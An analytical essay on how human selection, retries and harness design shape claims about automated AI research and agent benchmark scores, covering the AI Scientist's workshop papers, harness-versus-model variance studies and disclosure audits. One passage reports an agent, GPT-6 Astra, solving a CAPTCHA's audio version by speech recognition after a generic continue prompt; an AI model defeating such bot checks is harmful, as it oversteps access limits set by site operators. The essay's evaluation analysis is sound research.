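With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by the AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", welcomes negative results. Its reviewers read 43 papers and knew that some came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one of the three an average score of 6.33, above the acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the top-scoring paper, but Yamada and colleagues withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw all three.

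The workshop accepts about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, so one acceptance is weak evidence that the AI Scientist's papers match an average submission. It is also weak evidence that they are worse, since three average papers would get at most one acceptance about 22% of the time.

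The three papers came from a much larger pool. The table shows how much the system generated for each paper. People picked one item to take forward at every step.

| Final paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Above threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 | Yes |
| Label noise calibration | Same 25 | 6 | 7 | No |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | No |

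There were 161 ideas, 30 attempts and 37 write-ups. People first looked for ideas that suited the workshop and that current language models could carry out. They then dropped experiments if the code had errors, if the design did not reflect the hypothesis, or if the first two stages produced no successful run. Last, they checked the drafts for missing citations, broken figures, duplicated graphics and excess length.

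Much of the last step is proofreading, which a script could do. Checking the design against the hypothesis takes scientific judgement, because the checker has to understand both the idea and the code. This check is also fallible, since the paper that scored 6.33 had overlapping training and test sets.

This selection counts as disclosed under Evron's rules, because the main text mentions the manual filtering and the supplement gives the counts. The abstract gives the workshop's acceptance rate but does not mention the filtering, so someone who reads only the abstract may think the system wrote just three papers and had one accepted.

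### Would the same papers have existed anyway?

Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because without it the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with many others. Choosing a draft does not alter it, and nobody edited the manuscripts, so the result supports the claim that the system can produce a paper of this standard.

However, if every idea had received as many attempts as the chosen ideas from its pool, the system would have made about 2,350 attempts instead of 30. It might then have produced thousands of manuscripts, and someone would still have had to pick three.

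The argument also doesn't establish a success rate. Of the 37 write-ups, one cleared the threshold, two did not, and the workshop did not review the other 34. The share good enough to pass could be anywhere from 3% to 95%, but it is probably near the bottom of that range because Yamada and colleagues describe the unselected outputs as lower in quality. The one-in-three success rate measures the AI Scientist together with the people who chose its papers, and with only three papers, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

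The experiment also doesn't show that the system can tell which of its papers is good. The system has an automated reviewer that could have made the selection. With its usual prompt, written for top conferences, this reviewer rated all three papers below the bar. After Yamada and colleagues adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it rated one above the bar, the same one that the human reviewers preferred. That is encouraging, but a random pick would match the human reviewers' preference a third of the time.

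A larger test is more informative. On papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of those that the conference had rejected, and rejected 17% of those that it had accepted. Suppose three of the 37 write-ups were good enough. At these error rates, the reviewer would pass two or three of them and about 18 of the others. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%. In an experiment at the NeurIPS conference, a second human committee scored the same 66% against the first committee's decisions. But the second committee accepted only 17% of the papers that the first had rejected, and that strictness matters when most of the pile is weak. (The two tests used different papers, so the comparison is rough.)

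Some of the human choices went beyond filtering. For the pest detection paper, people collected real-world datasets and changed the prompt to steer the system toward fields such as agriculture and public health. They then chose an idea that suited the pest dataset. Without that steering, the system might never have produced the paper, however many attempts it made. The pest detection paper was one of the two that fell short, so the successful paper does not depend on those steps.

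### Carl and Zochi

Around the same time, the companies AutoScience AI and Intology submitted work by their own systems, Carl and Zochi, to peer review. Yamada and colleagues argue that both had more human help. People wrote the related-work sections of Carl's papers and edited other parts. Carl's papers also went to a track for "tiny papers" with lower standards, where the average recommendation for each was to reject. For Zochi, people steered the experiments and made the figures.

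If autonomy means that nobody touched the text or the experiments, the AI Scientist was more autonomous than Carl or Zochi. But this comparison leaves out selection. A person who rejects 23 of 24 drafts has not changed the last one, but may have influenced what the reviewers read more than a person who redraws a figure. A fair comparison would need the number of discarded drafts for all three systems. Yamada and colleagues point out that Carl and Zochi are not openly available, which makes it hard to know how often people intervened. Their own claim can be questioned in this much detail because they published their counts.

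*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a Zochi paper accepted in 2025 by the main ACL conference, a leading venue for language research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report that humans were involved only in preparing the manuscript, reviewing it internally and replying to the conference's reviewers. Yamada and colleagues describe more human involvement, though they may be describing a different paper.

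Kirgis and colleagues also object to blind review as a test of automated research. Papers cost little to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. Yamada and colleagues avoid this problem because they submitted to only one venue and reported all three outcomes. Kirgis and colleagues' other objection, that reviewing is noisy, still applies. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

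### Choosing inside the system

The AI Scientist also selects among its own experiments. For the workshop papers, each attempt could try up to 21 versions of the experiment in the first stage and up to 12 in each of the next three. GPT-4o guided the search within each stage, and the version picked at the end of one stage was the starting point for the next. These choices were based partly on performance scores, which are affected by chance.

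Suppose that none of the changes helps and that each score has a random error of one point. The best of 12 versions will still score about 1.6 points above average. That gain disappears when the next stage reruns the code, so it does not add up to almost five points over three stages. But if the system reports the highest score from all 36 versions in those stages, the result is inflated by 2.1 points, while a baseline measured only once is not.

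The actual overstatement is probably smaller, because GPT-4o also considered training behaviour and figures, and some changes do help. Selection also did not make every result positive, since the paper that passed review reported that its method had failed.

The same effect complicates Yamada and colleagues' finding that the automated reviewer gave papers higher scores when a larger computing budget let the search try more versions, with totals from four to 32. Larger searches may well find better experiments. But under the same assumptions, the best of 16 equally good versions looks 1.8 points better than average, compared with 0.6 points for the best of two. A reviewer who sees only the paper can't tell improvement from luck.

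One paper from the template-based version presented results from every experiment the system had run. This helps readers judge the effect of selection, because they can see how many versions the best one was selected from. Yamada and colleagues nevertheless list it among the paper's faults, because papers do not normally show intermediate results.

### What fresh seeds and new data repair

The AI Scientist can repeat a chosen experiment with new random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. If the mean excludes the run that led to the choice, that run's luck doesn't inflate it. If the mean includes that run and three new ones, a quarter of the overstatement due to luck remains.

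New seeds do not change the test examples, though, so a version that happens to suit those examples will keep its advantage. The system also needs to be tested on data that played no part in the selection. Neither new seeds nor new data will fix a faulty experiment. In the workshop paper, a second test set from the same script would probably have overlapped with the training data too.

Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, measured how much of an apparent gain can disappear in this way. They ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same tasks in several configurations and repeated each run. A single fixed configuration scored 45.29%. Choosing the best configuration for each task, and scoring that choice on the same runs, gave 58.12%. When they chose on one run and scored on the other two, the result was 49.24%. The gain fell from 12.8 points to 4.0,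 with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.4. (Choosing from one run is less reliable than choosing from several, so 4.0 may be slightly too low.)

### Retrying the format and revising every answer

Different events can trigger a retry. Jin and colleagues studied this by changing one part of an agent at a time, across nine benchmarks, four models and more than 700,000 runs. Their basic harness gives the model a standard format for answers and actions. The next level also reports errors to the model and allows up to three retries. On simple question-answering tasks, this level retries only if the reply has no valid answer field. The highest level also has the model revise every response once, without telling it whether the response was right.

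SQuAD is a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer with each question. Qwen3.5-9B scored 36.6% with the basic harness, 78.6% when the harness retried badly formatted replies, and 79.3% when it also revised every answer. About 95% of the model's responses contained a correct answer in all three setups, so retrying more than doubled the score by fixing the format. The higher score supports a claim that the system delivers usable answers, but it is not evidence that the model understood more of the passages.

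The two policies also differ greatly in token use. In 96 comparisons on six benchmarks, adding error feedback and retries left typical token use almost unchanged and never lowered a score by five points or more. The compulsory revision roughly doubled token use and raised the score by at least five points in only seven comparisons. Because the model must revise every answer, it can also make correct answers wrong.

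A model that fails a task may succeed on a second run even if nothing has changed. Jin and colleagues therefore took tasks that Qwen3.5-9B had failed with the basic harness and compared a plain rerun with a run at the retry level.

| Cause of the first failure | Failures | Solved by an unchanged rerun | Solved with feedback and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution or answer format | 428 | 4.34% | 33.50% |
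| Missed step or broken rule | 53 | 9.43% | 9.43% |
| Missing knowledge or refusal to answer | 267 | 0.37% | 0.37% |

Feedback and retries solved five of the 53 failures in the second row, but rerunning the unchanged harness also solved five, so this result is not evidence that they helped. For execution and format failures, the benefit is much larger than one extra run would give. The comparison is uneven because the retry level allows up to four attempts in total, but even four independent reruns with a 4.34% chance each would solve only about 16% of these failures. The error feedback therefore probably accounts for much of the benefit. Jin and colleagues did not test feedback and retries separately, so the exact share is unknown.

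Chance also turns successes into failures. Across 14,400 pairs of runs on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, the retry level turned 365 failures into successes and 396 successes into failures. Counting only the new successes would have made the intervention look helpful when it had no net benefit.

What triggers a retry matters in automated research too. Miyai and colleagues' system made edits in response to low scores as well as crashes, so a paper that reports "up to 50 iterations" should also state what triggered them.

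### When the discovery is a better harness

Some systems use a language model to improve a harness automatically. They test a version on benchmark tasks, revise it using the results, and repeat. Their developers often report the final score on the same tasks, so a higher score may come from a better design or just from many attempts with feedback.

Experiments published in July 2026 compared evolved harnesses with two simpler methods that had similar feedback and computing budgets: parallel sampling, which makes several independent attempts at a task, and sequential refinement, which repeatedly revises one attempt. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the evolved harnesses did not consistently beat either method. They brought only marginal improvements on tasks not used in the search.

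Newer models may do better, and a good design may help more on other benchmarks. But a team that says its system has discovered a better harness needs to show that the harness beats plain resampling at the same cost and still helps on new tasks.

### Which human help counts?

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and each had $3,000 for model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6. One received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the agents had completed all of the engineering without human help.

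The researchers logged three interventions during the runs. They patched a bug in OpenClaw that crashed sessions, extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were too hard to read. They call the patch "logistical", as they do supplying credentials and setting up the repository. They describe the extension and the rewrites separately, as help that came after the agents had finished the engineering.

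This distinction mostly holds for the claim about engineering, since the agents managed their own computing jobs and ran hundreds of experiments. The patch is the hardest part to classify. After each crash, it opened a fresh session with a brief description of what had gone wrong and an instruction to resume work from the saved files. One run needed 14 resets and the other needed five. The agent lost some of its accumulated context each time, which could worsen two of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues report: forgetting instructions and failing to abandon dead ends.

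They argue that the resets made little difference, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite very different numbers of resets. Two runs on different questions are weak evidence for that, and the run with 14 resets received the lower grade. Their other check is more convincing. They gave the same question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its native harness, and saw nearly all of the same failures.

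The extension matters to a claim about research judgement because researchers have to decide when a paper is finished. Both agents had submitted drafts that their own review process rated "Weak Reject". Kirgis and colleagues gave them another day because they wanted to see the best the agents could do. If the agents had produced a good paper that day, it would have come from a retry after a disappointing result. One agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed, and the other still rated its final draft a "Weak Reject".

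Both papers were poor, and the agents' self-reviews were right to reject them. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well, so the rejections do not show that the agents could recognise a good paper. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Some of the human judgement came before the logged runs. Agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues added a rule that the agents should explore for 48 hours before writing, unless another agent judged the exploration sufficient. One agent still stopped exploring after five hours. The rule builds advice about how to do research into the harness, and a count of interventions during the run would not include it.

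The agents failed despite all this help, which strengthens the conclusion that they could not do the research alone. If the papers had passed, the same help would have made it harder to give the agents full credit.

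## How much of a benchmark score belongs to the harness?

Counting individual retries and patches requires a detailed log, which many publications don't include. A quicker test is to run the same model in a different harness and see how much the score changes. In a May 2026 position paper, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues use such comparisons to argue that on long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does.

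A model relies on its harness to preserve information between steps and to report errors. A better model makes fewer errors, but Zhang and colleagues argue that what happens after an error depends on the harness. They exclude short tasks and comparisons in which one model is far stronger than the others from this claim.

### Splitting the variance

Let $B(M,H)$ be the score of model $M$ under harness $H$. If every model runs under every harness, the variance of the scores splits exactly into three parts:

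$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H B\big]}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M B\big]}_{\text{harness}} + \text{interaction}.$$

The model part measures how much average scores differ between models, and the harness part measures how much they differ between harnesses. The interaction is the remainder, which is large when a harness suits some models better than others.

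Zhang and colleagues also use two simpler measures. Harness variance is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, and model variance is the variance across models under one harness. Wang and colleagues prove, in the MedicalHarness paper, that the averages of both measures contain the whole interaction:

$$\overline{HV} = \text{harness} + \text{interaction}, \qquad \overline{MV} = \text{model} + \text{interaction}.$$

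A large harness variance therefore doesn't show that some harnesses are better in general, because it could also arise if each harness helped some models and hurt others. In their claim, Zhang and colleagues count the interaction between harness and model toward the harness, but it depends on both and could equally be counted toward the model.

### A grid of three models and three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues tested their claim on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination. Their minimal harness kept the whole history, used long tool descriptions and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried after timeouts and similar errors. The full harness added self-checks, retries of malformed output and rollback to an earlier state.

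| Harness | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 12.17 | 29.56 | 13.72 | |

The harness variance averages 18.48 and the model variance 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. The three-way split of the same scores attributes 87.6% of the variance to the harness, 2.9% to the model and 9.5% to the interaction, so about three quarters of the "model variance" of 2.37 is interaction. The interaction also includes chance differences between runs, but these were small, since the two runs of each combination never differed by more than a point.

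The order of two models changed from one harness to another in six of the nine possible comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a half-point lead, or one task in 200 attempts, and the models separated by that lead were tied in the first of the two runs.

The shares also depend on which models and harnesses are in the grid. Zhang and colleagues picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and designed the harnesses to differ. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three under every harness would raise the share due to the choice of model from 3% to 81%, with the same harnesses. They do not claim that their ratio is universal.

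### Examples from public leaderboards

They also collected cases in which a model's score changed with its harness.

| Benchmark | Model | Change of harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | SEAL to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent to xAI's own | 58.6% to 72–75% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent to HAL Generalist | 68% to 34% |
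| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 (medium effort) | SWE-agent to HAL Generalist | 46% to 12% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | One fixed model | New prompt, middleware and checks | 52.8% to 66.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | Automated harness search | 69.7% to 77.0% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the scores of six leading models fell within 4.9 points of each other under SEAL, a standard harness. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, about twice that spread. Zhang and colleagues call this ratio a lower bound on the ratio of harness variance to model variance for that benchmark.

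The 9.5-point difference comes from one model and one pair of harnesses, and other pairs might differ less, so it isn't a lower bound on the effect of changing harnesses. The six models were the leaders, so their scores were likely to be close together. The comparison also can't show whether the other five would have gained as much from Claude Code, so it can't separate the harness's own effect from its interaction with the model.

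People are more likely to publish a harness change that made a big difference, so this hand-picked list shows that large effects occur but not how common they are. Different teams also produced these scores, possibly with different budgets, and the SWE-bench Pro figures come from Morph, which sells software for coding agents.

Adding a search tool called WarpGrep to an otherwise identical set-up reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but this is weaker evidence of an interaction between model and harness than it seems. Zhang and colleagues report gains of 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. If both models received the tool, they could have changed places only if they started within about a tenth of a point of each other.

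### What crossed experiments found

A crossed experiment avoids most of these problems by running every model in every harness on the same tasks. MedicalHarness crosses five models with five harnesses and runs each task three times per combination, for a total of 8,025 runs. On average across its four kinds of task, the model accounts for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

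Changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness on all four kinds of task. The harness mattered most relative to the model on finding facts in long patient histories, where the ratio of harness variance to model variance was 0.64. When Wang and colleagues included only three of the five models, that ratio rose to 1.45, so the harness had the larger effect.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Its main comparison covers three models, four general-purpose harnesses and six benchmarks, for a total of 72 configurations and 35,472 scheduled attempts. A fourth model ran on four of the benchmarks. The paper does not split the variance, but its published average scores are enough to calculate the split. In this table, the interaction includes any chance variation that remains after four runs per task.

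| Benchmark | Models × harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 4 × 4 | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 4 × 4 | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench-45 | 4 × 4 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| ClawMark | 3 × 4 | 29% | 30% | 42% |
| AgentSkillOS | 3 × 4 | 11% | 58% | 31% |
| LOCA-Bench | 4 × 4 | 9% | 67% | 23% |

The harness hardly matters on VitaBench, which simulates customer services, but it matters far more than the model on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning over long contexts. MiniMax M3 scored 12.67 there with Pi CLI and 87.00 with Codex CLI, and all four models did best with Codex CLI. On SWE-bench-45, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax by about six points with Codex CLI and trailed it by about 31 with OpenCode.

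Zhang and colleagues state in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that their claim would be refuted if model variance exceeded harness variance in a crossed experiment on long tasks with comparable models. In these results, once Qwen, the weakest model on VitaBench, is left out, the other three average between 42.3 and 48.7, model variance is 15.1 and harness variance is 9.2. Whether this refutes the claim depends on whether models six points apart are "comparable", and Zhang and colleagues admit that their definition is informal. The definition needs to be set before the results are known, because if only models with nearly equal scores count as comparable, model variance has to be small and the claim becomes true almost by definition.

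### Do harnesses rank the models in the same order?

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked whether two harnesses would rank the same models alike. They reanalysed 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using a statistical model of whether each run succeeded. Their measure of agreement between harnesses is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n + \sigma_{MA}^2 + \sigma_{e}^2/n}.$$

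Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance from models being better at some tasks than others, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from the interaction between model and harness, $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance, and $n$ is the number of tasks. A value near 1 means changing the harness would barely affect the ranking.

Agreement was 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses and many combinations were missing. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

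Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by $n$ but leaves $\sigma_{MA}^2$ unchanged. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Across all nine benchmarks together, they could not tell whether models or harnesses varied more. They put the probability at 84% that success on particular tasks depended more on the harness than on the model. Two harnesses with the same average score may therefore solve different tasks.

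### Is any harness best overall?

The studies disagree about how much the harness matters. In *When Agents Fail*, OpenCode ranked first across models, and it stayed first when Zhang and colleagues left out any one model or benchmark. In MedicalHarness, the best harness had a clear lead over the runner-up in only two of 20 combinations of model and task type. Both involved Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

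*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly edit a program to improve its score on a mathematical problem. It tests 30 harnesses on 12 model-problem pairs, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The baseline harness always asks the model to edit the best program so far. The other harnesses use different rules for choosing which program to edit next or for dividing the budget.

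The strongest harness edited the best program 80% of the time and a randomly chosen earlier program the rest of the time. It appeared to beat the baseline across the pairings, but correcting for the number of harnesses tested raised the p-value from 0.023 to 0.678, so the lead could easily be luck. OpenEvolve, a popular and much more elaborate system, ranked lowest. However, Gupta and colleagues ran each harness only five times per pairing, so they could have missed a modest but real advantage.

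These results are compatible if the type of harness matters. Gupta and colleagues varied little except the search, while the harnesses in *When Agents Fail* also differ in their tools, prompts and error handling. Some of those differences can prevent a run from producing any usable result, which makes it more likely that one harness will do badly everywhere.

### Interventions are only part of the harness effect

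A new harness can change a score without altering anything the model wrote. Wang and colleagues showed this with MH-Lab, a small harness whose parts they switched off one at a time. When they stopped summarising old history, 67 of Qwen3.6's 72 browser runs exceeded the input limit, and its score fell from 0.44 to 0.05. When they hid the tools behind a search function, the model kept calling tools by name, and the harness rejected those calls in 95 of 96 calculation runs. The model's score stayed the same, but it used three times as many tokens. Context and tool format caused these changes, so a count of repairs or substitutions would not include them.

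In the grid of three models and three harnesses, moving from the minimal to the full harness raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. The full harness added interventions such as retries, output repair and rollbacks, but it also had shorter context and different tools, so no one can tell from the scores how many points the interventions contributed.

Harness variance can also understate the harness's effect on scores. An intervention that every harness shares adds nothing to the variance between them, even if it raises every score. Even the minimal harness in that grid let the model try again after one malformed reply, so its scores don't measure performance without retries. In the original ComtradeBench, a single harness handled retries for every model, so a table comparing those models would have shown no harness variance.

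There is better evidence about where interventions are likely to matter. On two of MedicalHarness's task types, harnesses usually differed more in how often a run ended with an answer than in how good the answers were. In eight of ten cases, scores on questions the model answered in every harness differed by only 0.02 to 0.06, while the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 0.54. Turning on a submission check in ZeroClaw, one of the five harnesses, raised Qwen3.6's score on patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51.

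*When Agents Fail* reports a similar case, in which MiniMax scored 36.44 on AgentSkillOS with Codex CLI. Just over a third of the runs ended normally with a valid result, and those averaged about 95. Retrying or repairing the other runs could therefore raise the score considerably, although their tasks may have been harder. On ClawMark, however, Kimi K2.7 averaged 11.96 in Codex CLI and 70.36 in OpenCode. Every Codex CLI run ended cleanly, so repairing failed endings could not have closed that gap.

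### Who started each step?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, come closest to measuring interventions separately. They ran five recent models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, for a total of 66 configurations. Their analysis separated steps the model took on its own, steps it took after a prompt from the harness, and steps the harness performed itself.

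One study examined ten pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same Terminal-Bench 4 task in two harnesses, OpenHands and PI. It found 192 signs of failure that called for a response, and the model started 180 of those responses (94%) itself. This is evidence against the view that recovery depends on the harness alone.

The 94% figure is not the share of the score that models earned. There is no failure signal to count when a harness repairs a reply before the model sees an error, or when a command never returns. Responses can also vary in effect, from changing nothing to deciding a whole run. The ten pairs cover only two harnesses, and Li and colleagues did not repeat runs to measure how much results vary by chance.

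Some of their other counts help estimate the effect of particular steps. When the output limit cut off a model's reply, the harness openJiuwen asked the model to continue. It did this in 100 of its 1,410 runs, and 48 of those 100 scored above zero. Continuing therefore added at most 3.4 points to openJiuwen's average across models and benchmarks, even if all 48 would otherwise have scored zero. The effect on one model could be larger.

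OpenHands ended a run when the model repeated a failing action several times. It ended 55 runs this way, and only one of them scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi K3 repeated an edit command that lacked a required part. Those 48 were 17% of Kimi K3's runs in OpenHands. The model did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing.

Splitting the credit for a score between the harness and the model can be arbitrary when success depends on both, as one pair of runs shows. In both openJiuwen and PI, Kimi K3 left out the command that closes an image editor, and the program hung. PI had no default time limit, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and scored zero. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and told the model it had done so. Kimi used that information to identify the missing command, checked that the image was already correct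 and passed the task.

When a harness prompts a step, it can be just as unclear whether to credit the harness or the model. On one task, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA and asked the human user to complete it. In PI and DeepSeek Harness, the run ended there and scored zero. openJiuwen sent a generic message to continue, and the model then used speech recognition to pass the audio version of the CAPTCHA and completed the task. The message did not tell the model to do this, but without the message the model had stopped. openJiuwen sent this message in nine of GPT's 120 runs on that benchmark, and it changed the outcome relative to both other harnesses in only one.

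### Compare models, or compare combinations?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* gives two options for ranking models. One is to run all the models in a single disclosed harness, which gives a ranking valid for that harness. The other is to run them in several harnesses and report how the ranking changes. *Finding the Right Fit* shows how much can depend on this choice. The table gives its results for two models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

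| Basis of comparison | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands for both | 57.1% | 49.2% | Claude by 7.9 |
| PI for both | 30.2% | 60.3% | GPT by 30.2 |
| Average of four shared harnesses | 40.9% | 54.0% | GPT by 13.1 |
| Each vendor's own harness | 49.2% | 55.6% | GPT by 6.3 |
| Best harness tested for each | 57.1% | 60.3% | GPT by 3.2 |

With one run per task, the gap between two models has a standard error of up to about nine points. Claude's lead in OpenHands may therefore be due to chance, and so may GPT's leads in the last two rows. But the gap changed by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

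A shared harness can still bias a comparison, because its repairs help some models more than others, as with models A and B earlier. Testing the models with several harnesses reveals some of this bias, but their average scores still depend on which harnesses are included.

The alternative is to measure the model and harness together. People always use an agent with some harness, and a company choosing an agent needs to know how the whole product performs and what it costs. GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94, a difference that a ranking of models alone would hide.

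Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks rank fixed combinations of model and harness much more reliably than they rank the underlying models. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for the combinations and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models. Differences between harnesses count as useful information when ranking combinations, but as error when ranking models.

Each approach suits a different kind of claim. Zhang and colleagues accept that the combination of model and harness is what matters in deployment, and they object only when readers treat the result as a ranking of models.

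### Reporting scores along a ladder

A score from a single harness shows how an agent performs at only one level of support. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the scaffold's strength alongside the score. In the study, agents picked 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. They had ten attempts per session, with feedback after each one.

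The study tested Claude Code with five levels of guidance. An open prompt explained only the task and the tools. Two light scaffolds suggested strategies or offered summaries of research papers. Two heavy scaffolds required the agent to justify each attempt with evidence or to adapt a published method.

| Scaffold | Average of best scores | Range | Attempts with a new kind of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
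| Open prompt | 33.7 | 32.5–34.0 | 27% |
| Light: list of strategies | 33.8 | 33.7–34.0 | 43% |
| Light: research papers | 33.6 | 33.4–33.7 | 38% |
| Heavy: justify with evidence | 32.9 | 32.5–33.3 | 34% |
| Heavy: adapt a published method | 34.0 | 32.6–34.9 | 67% |

Stronger guidance did not steadily raise the score. The scaffold that required a published method produced the best single result, 34.9, but its average was only 0.3 points above the open prompt's, and its scores varied widely between sessions. The guidance had a clearer effect on how the agent worked, though this finding also calls for caution because Claude Opus 4.7 both ran the agent and labelled its attempts.

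Comparing the open-prompt and scaffolded results changes a claim about autonomy more than a claim about performance. Kang and colleagues describe the winning strategy as composed without human design input. The agent chose and combined the methods, but people had required it to adapt an earlier method on every attempt. Reporting both results lets a reader see that difference.

Kang and colleagues vary how much the harness tells the agent to do. For studying hidden interventions, it is more useful to vary how much the harness does itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the paper on ComtradeBench, labels its three set-ups as levels of this kind of harness involvement. At L0 the harness makes every important decision, at L1 the model decides only whether to retry or skip, and at L2 the model makes every important decision.

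If the score is high at L0 but falls at L2, the agent depends on work the harness was doing. An intermediate level can help show which part of that work matters, provided it isolates a decision that models make differently. ComtradeBench's L1 did not isolate one, because no model chose to skip.

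## What should be logged so that a reader can tell what was tested?

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The reports had used different harnesses, and neither gave enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable.

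They then scored twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones without agents. Each paper received a score in each of five fields, with 0 if the information was absent, 0.5 if it was partial and 1 if the paper or its code repository disclosed it. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores in the fields that apply.

| Field | Information it covers | Average of the eight agent papers |
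|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 |
| Harness | Name and version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment image | 0.44 |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, passes per task, date | 0.56 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and money | 0.00 |
| Failures | Counts by cause, tied to tasks | 0.31 |

The agent papers average 0.38 overall and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers discloses what it cost to run the models, and none pins the environment image (the packaged operating system and software the agent works in). Several identify the image by a tag, but maintainers can later attach the same tag to different software. A digest avoids this problem because it is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents.

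The agent papers score slightly higher on the harness field than on the other fields, so including it does not lower their average, contrary to Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion. Without that field, which does not apply to the older benchmarks, the agent papers average 0.36.

One person scored every paper in a single pass. That rater flagged three borderline scores, and the agent average stays between 0.36 and 0.39 however those are settled. A rater who was stricter throughout could move it further. For two papers, the rater had only the abstract and the code repository, so those papers may disclose more than their scores suggest. The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not later papers that report results on them, which may score higher or lower.

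### Undeclared subsets and missing counts

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi use the term "silent subsetting" for running only part of a benchmark and reporting the result without saying so. Running part of a benchmark is often reasonable, since a complete agent run on the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench can cost thousands of dollars per model. But readers can't calculate a range for the full score unless they know how many tasks were left out. They could do this for OpenAI's result because they knew it omitted 23 tasks.

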